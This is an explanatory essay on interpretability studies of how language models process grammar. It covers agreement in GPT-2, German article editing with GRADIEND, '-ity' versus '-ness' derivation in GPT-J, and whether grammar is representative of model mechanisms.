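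Sentences in which the subject is the *second* noun, such as "The lawyers that the minister", are more useful. If GPT-2 Medium used only the first noun, it should have preferred the wrong verb in Finlayson and colleagues' sentences of this kind. It still preferred the right verb, but less strongly, which suggests that the first noun interferes with a mechanism that also uses the structure of the sentence.

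### The German words for "the"

The German articles that Drechsel and colleagues studied are a harder test because their form depends on both gender and case. The nominative marks the subject, the accusative the direct object, the dative usually the indirect object, and the genitive a possessor.

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
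| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

The table has twelve cells but only six articles, and "der" appears in three of the cells. A model that used gender and case should treat those three cells as different situations with the same output, whereas a model that had memorised phrases might connect them because they share a word.

Drechsel and colleagues tested this in six models with 109 million to 3.2 billion weights. They collected Wikipedia sentences for each cell, hid the article, and calculated how the model's weights would have to change for it to fill in the article from another cell instead.

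Their method, GRADIEND, compresses these gradients into a single number $h$ between −1 and 1 and then expands it into a change to all the selected weights. With $\text{dec}$ for the expansion and $\alpha$ for the strength of the change, the edited weights are

$$\widetilde{W} = W + \alpha \cdot \text{dec}(h), \qquad h = \pm 1$$

The sign of $h$ determines the direction of the replacement. Drechsel and colleagues considered only strengths that kept at least 99% of the model's performance on text without articles, and chose the one that made the new article most likely.

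An edit trained on one combination of gender and case could have one of three effects. It might change only that combination. It might spread grammatically, so that changing masculine to feminine for subjects also does so in other cases. Or it might spread to unrelated combinations that happen to use the same article.

The table gives the increase in the probability of "die", in percentage points, for three edits that replace "der" with "die". Bold marks the increase in the cell each edit targets.

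| Model and edit | Masculine nominative | Feminine dative | Feminine genitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT, masculine to feminine subjects | **0.04** | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GermanBERT, feminine genitive to accusative | 0.66 | 1.40 | **1.85** |
| GBERT, feminine dative to accusative | 0.70 | **4.20** | 0.45 |

All nine changes are statistically significant, even the one that rounds to zero. The last two rows show clear spillover, because an edit that moves feminine nouns from the dative or genitive to the accusative should not affect masculine subjects; "die" is never correct with a masculine singular noun. Across all twelve cells, the results fitted neither a pure rule nor unlimited spillover. Llama-3.2-3B, the largest model, lacked some of the spillover found in the others, which may mean that larger models memorise less.

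Drechsel and colleagues also compared the 1,000 weights that each edit changed most. For edits that exchanged the same two articles in different cells, the highest overlap between two edits averaged 75–90% across models, depending on the articles. For edits with no articles in common, it averaged 38.9%. They conclude from this overlap and the spillover that the models partly memorise.

The spillover is real, but a model that knew the table perfectly could also produce it. Suppose the logit of each article $t$ is a general bias $b_t$ plus a separate weight $w_{t,c}$ for the current cell $c$:

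$$z_t = b_t + w_{t,c}$$

With suitable weights, this model always picks the right article. The most direct way to make it pick "die" instead of "der" for masculine subjects is to follow the gradient of $z_{\text{die}} - z_{\text{der}}$. This adds $\alpha$ to both the bias and the cell's weight for "die", and subtracts $\alpha$ from both for "der".

| Cells in this invented model | Gain of "die" over the correct article |
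|---|---|
| Masculine nominative, the edited cell | $4\alpha$ |
| Other cells that use "der" | $2\alpha$ |
| Cells that use "dem", "den", "des" or "das" | $\alpha$ |

The edit affects the other "der" cells more than the rest, even though the model has a separate weight for each cell and keeps the cells distinct. This spillover comes from the bias in the output stage, which all cells share. Real models also need components that promote "die" wherever it is correct, so edits that swap the same articles would probably change many of the same weights.

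GRADIEND is trained to produce no change when it receives a gradient from one of the other ten cells, but its training does not penalise an edit for affecting the model's predictions in those cells. The German results therefore show that article choices share weights, but they are weaker evidence of memorisation than Drechsel and colleagues suggest. Patching gender and case separately, before the model selects an article, would be a better test.

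Most of the shifts were below one percentage point, and in a manual check only 83% of the automatic gender and case labels were correct. Drechsel and colleagues gave the GPT-style models an extra classifier that could read the next few tokens, including the noun, so the results don't show how such models select an article when generating text.

### New words, exceptions and swaps

A model can answer correctly on familiar words by applying a rule or by recalling stored cases, and testing it on new words may not show which it does. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, point out that rules and analogies make the same predictions when a pattern is regular. If every plural noun takes "are", a new plural noun will take "are" whether the model applies a rule or copies the most similar nouns.

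They therefore studied a less regular choice, whether an adjective forms a noun with "-ity" or "-ness". They invented 50 adjectives with each of four endings and tested which noun GPT-J, a model with public training data, preferred. They then fitted two kinds of cognitive model to the same data, one that learns rules and one that compares each word with stored examples. The table shows how often the best version of each kind made the same choice as GPT-J.

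| Ending | Invented example | Rules | Stored examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| -able | tegornable | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | friquish | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | cormasive | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | momogorous | 65.7% | 70.3% |

The rule model and the stored-example model did equally well on the regular endings. The stored-example model did better on the variable ones, but its advantage over the best rule model was statistically significant only for "-ous". For the invented adjective "pepulative", for example, the rule model chose "-ity", while GPT-J chose "-ness", probably because "manipulativeness" is much more common than "manipulativity" in its training data.

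Hofmann and colleagues also found that the frequency of individual words affected GPT-J's preferences for regular endings, which a rule would not predict. They conclude that GPT-J forms nouns ending in "-ity" and "-ness" by analogy. This doesn't show whether models handle agreement with a rule or a set of cases, because English has no general rule for "-ity" and "-ness" that a model could have learned instead.

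Frequency effects also occur in agreement, at least in older models. According to Chang and Bergen's survey, error rates exceeded 30% for rare verbs in grammatical but meaningless sentences, and models favoured the more common form of a verb. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) trained several copies of BERT with different verb frequencies. The results were consistent with a model that applies the agreement rule in general but has trouble overriding a strong preference for one form, or learning which form is singular. A frequency effect can therefore occur even if the model has learned the rule.

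Learning order provides different evidence. If rules grow out of stored cases, a model should learn behaviour specific to single words first. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested this in GPT-2 Small with verbs like "give", where "to the" usually introduces a person, and verbs like "go", where it usually introduces a place. They measured how much the model's next-word predictions differed between verbs at 450 points in training.

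The two classes began to separate about 50 steps before verbs within either class began to differ from each other. For two other verb classes, both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. In a baseline that only counted which words occurred with each verb, differences between single verbs appeared first and clear classes later. This is good evidence against a simple store of cases, though it comes from the behaviour of one small model and does not identify any components.

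But GPT-2 learned relative clauses with verbs like "speak" at about step 950 and those with verbs like "give" at about step 1,900. So it learned something broader than a single verb but narrower than a rule for all relative clauses. The question may therefore be how broad a mechanism is, rather than whether it is one rule or a list of words.

A better test with new words would remove spelling cues to number. A model could predict "are" after "the wugs" because "wugs" ends in "s". Suppose a text introduces an invented noun with "These dax arrived yesterday" and continues "The dax near the cabinet". A store of noun–verb pairs would have no entry for "dax", and the word's spelling doesn't show whether it is singular or plural. If the model preferred "are", and replacing the known agreement head's output with its output from a version beginning "This dax arrived yesterday" reversed that preference,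 the head would be carrying number for a noun the model had never seen.

Even this result would not rule out analogy, since the model might treat "dax" like a familiar noun that often follows "these". Exceptions help because they separate grammatical category from surface similarity, just as "an hour" separates sound from spelling. "Children" is plural without a final "s", and "news" is singular with one, so a plural detector should be active on "children" but not on "news". A researcher would then have to change the detector and see whether the verb changed.

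Swaps between constructions test how far the mechanism extends beyond its original sentences. Yao and colleagues' swaps between relative clauses and prepositional phrases succeeded. This favours a more general mechanism over a store of separate cases, which would be unlikely to use the same signal after both constructions. Swaps involving adverbs failed, which is evidence against a single rule for all agreement, although the failure may affect only the last neurons in the circuit.

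*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models can follow the rules of invented languages when given those rules in the prompt, including the rules of a language that changes English word order. Its checks against memorisation included web searches for the rules and a test of whether short word sequences in eight text collections could predict the answers. The results support the view that models can apply a rule to new material, but they don't show that models handle English agreement in the same way, since following an explicit instruction may use quite different components.

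### Whether grammar is a typical case

Even if agreement turns out to depend on a compact, general mechanism, most of what a language model learns may not have this form. Researchers choose grammar partly because it is convenient. Niu and colleagues note that grammar provides precise minimal pairs, whereas a fact such as Canada's capital has endless false alternatives. They also observe that researchers had applied circuit methods to only a few tasks.

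The same selection happens within grammar. Agreement is regular and has only two possible answers, so one direction in a model's activations can represent the whole contrast. Minimal pairs are much harder to construct for whether a clause is complete, and researchers know far less about how models end sentences. This may be because the mechanism is messier or because the experiments are harder, and we can't tell which from published successes alone.

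The best reply is that knowing the correct word lets researchers recognise failures as well as successes. That is how they could recognise the weakness of BERT's number neurons and the adverb problem in Pythia-1B. If a method gives misleading results on agreement, we have little reason to trust it on tasks where no one can check the answer. This is a good reason to study grammar first, but it supports confidence in the methods more than claims about how models handle other tasks.

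Researchers could test how typical grammar is by choosing tasks at random from ordinary text, before knowing whether a circuit is easy to find, and reporting every failure. For instance, they could sample a thousand next-word predictions and count how many depend on a small set of components that also works on new examples. If the proportion were much lower than for agreement, the selection objection would be correct.
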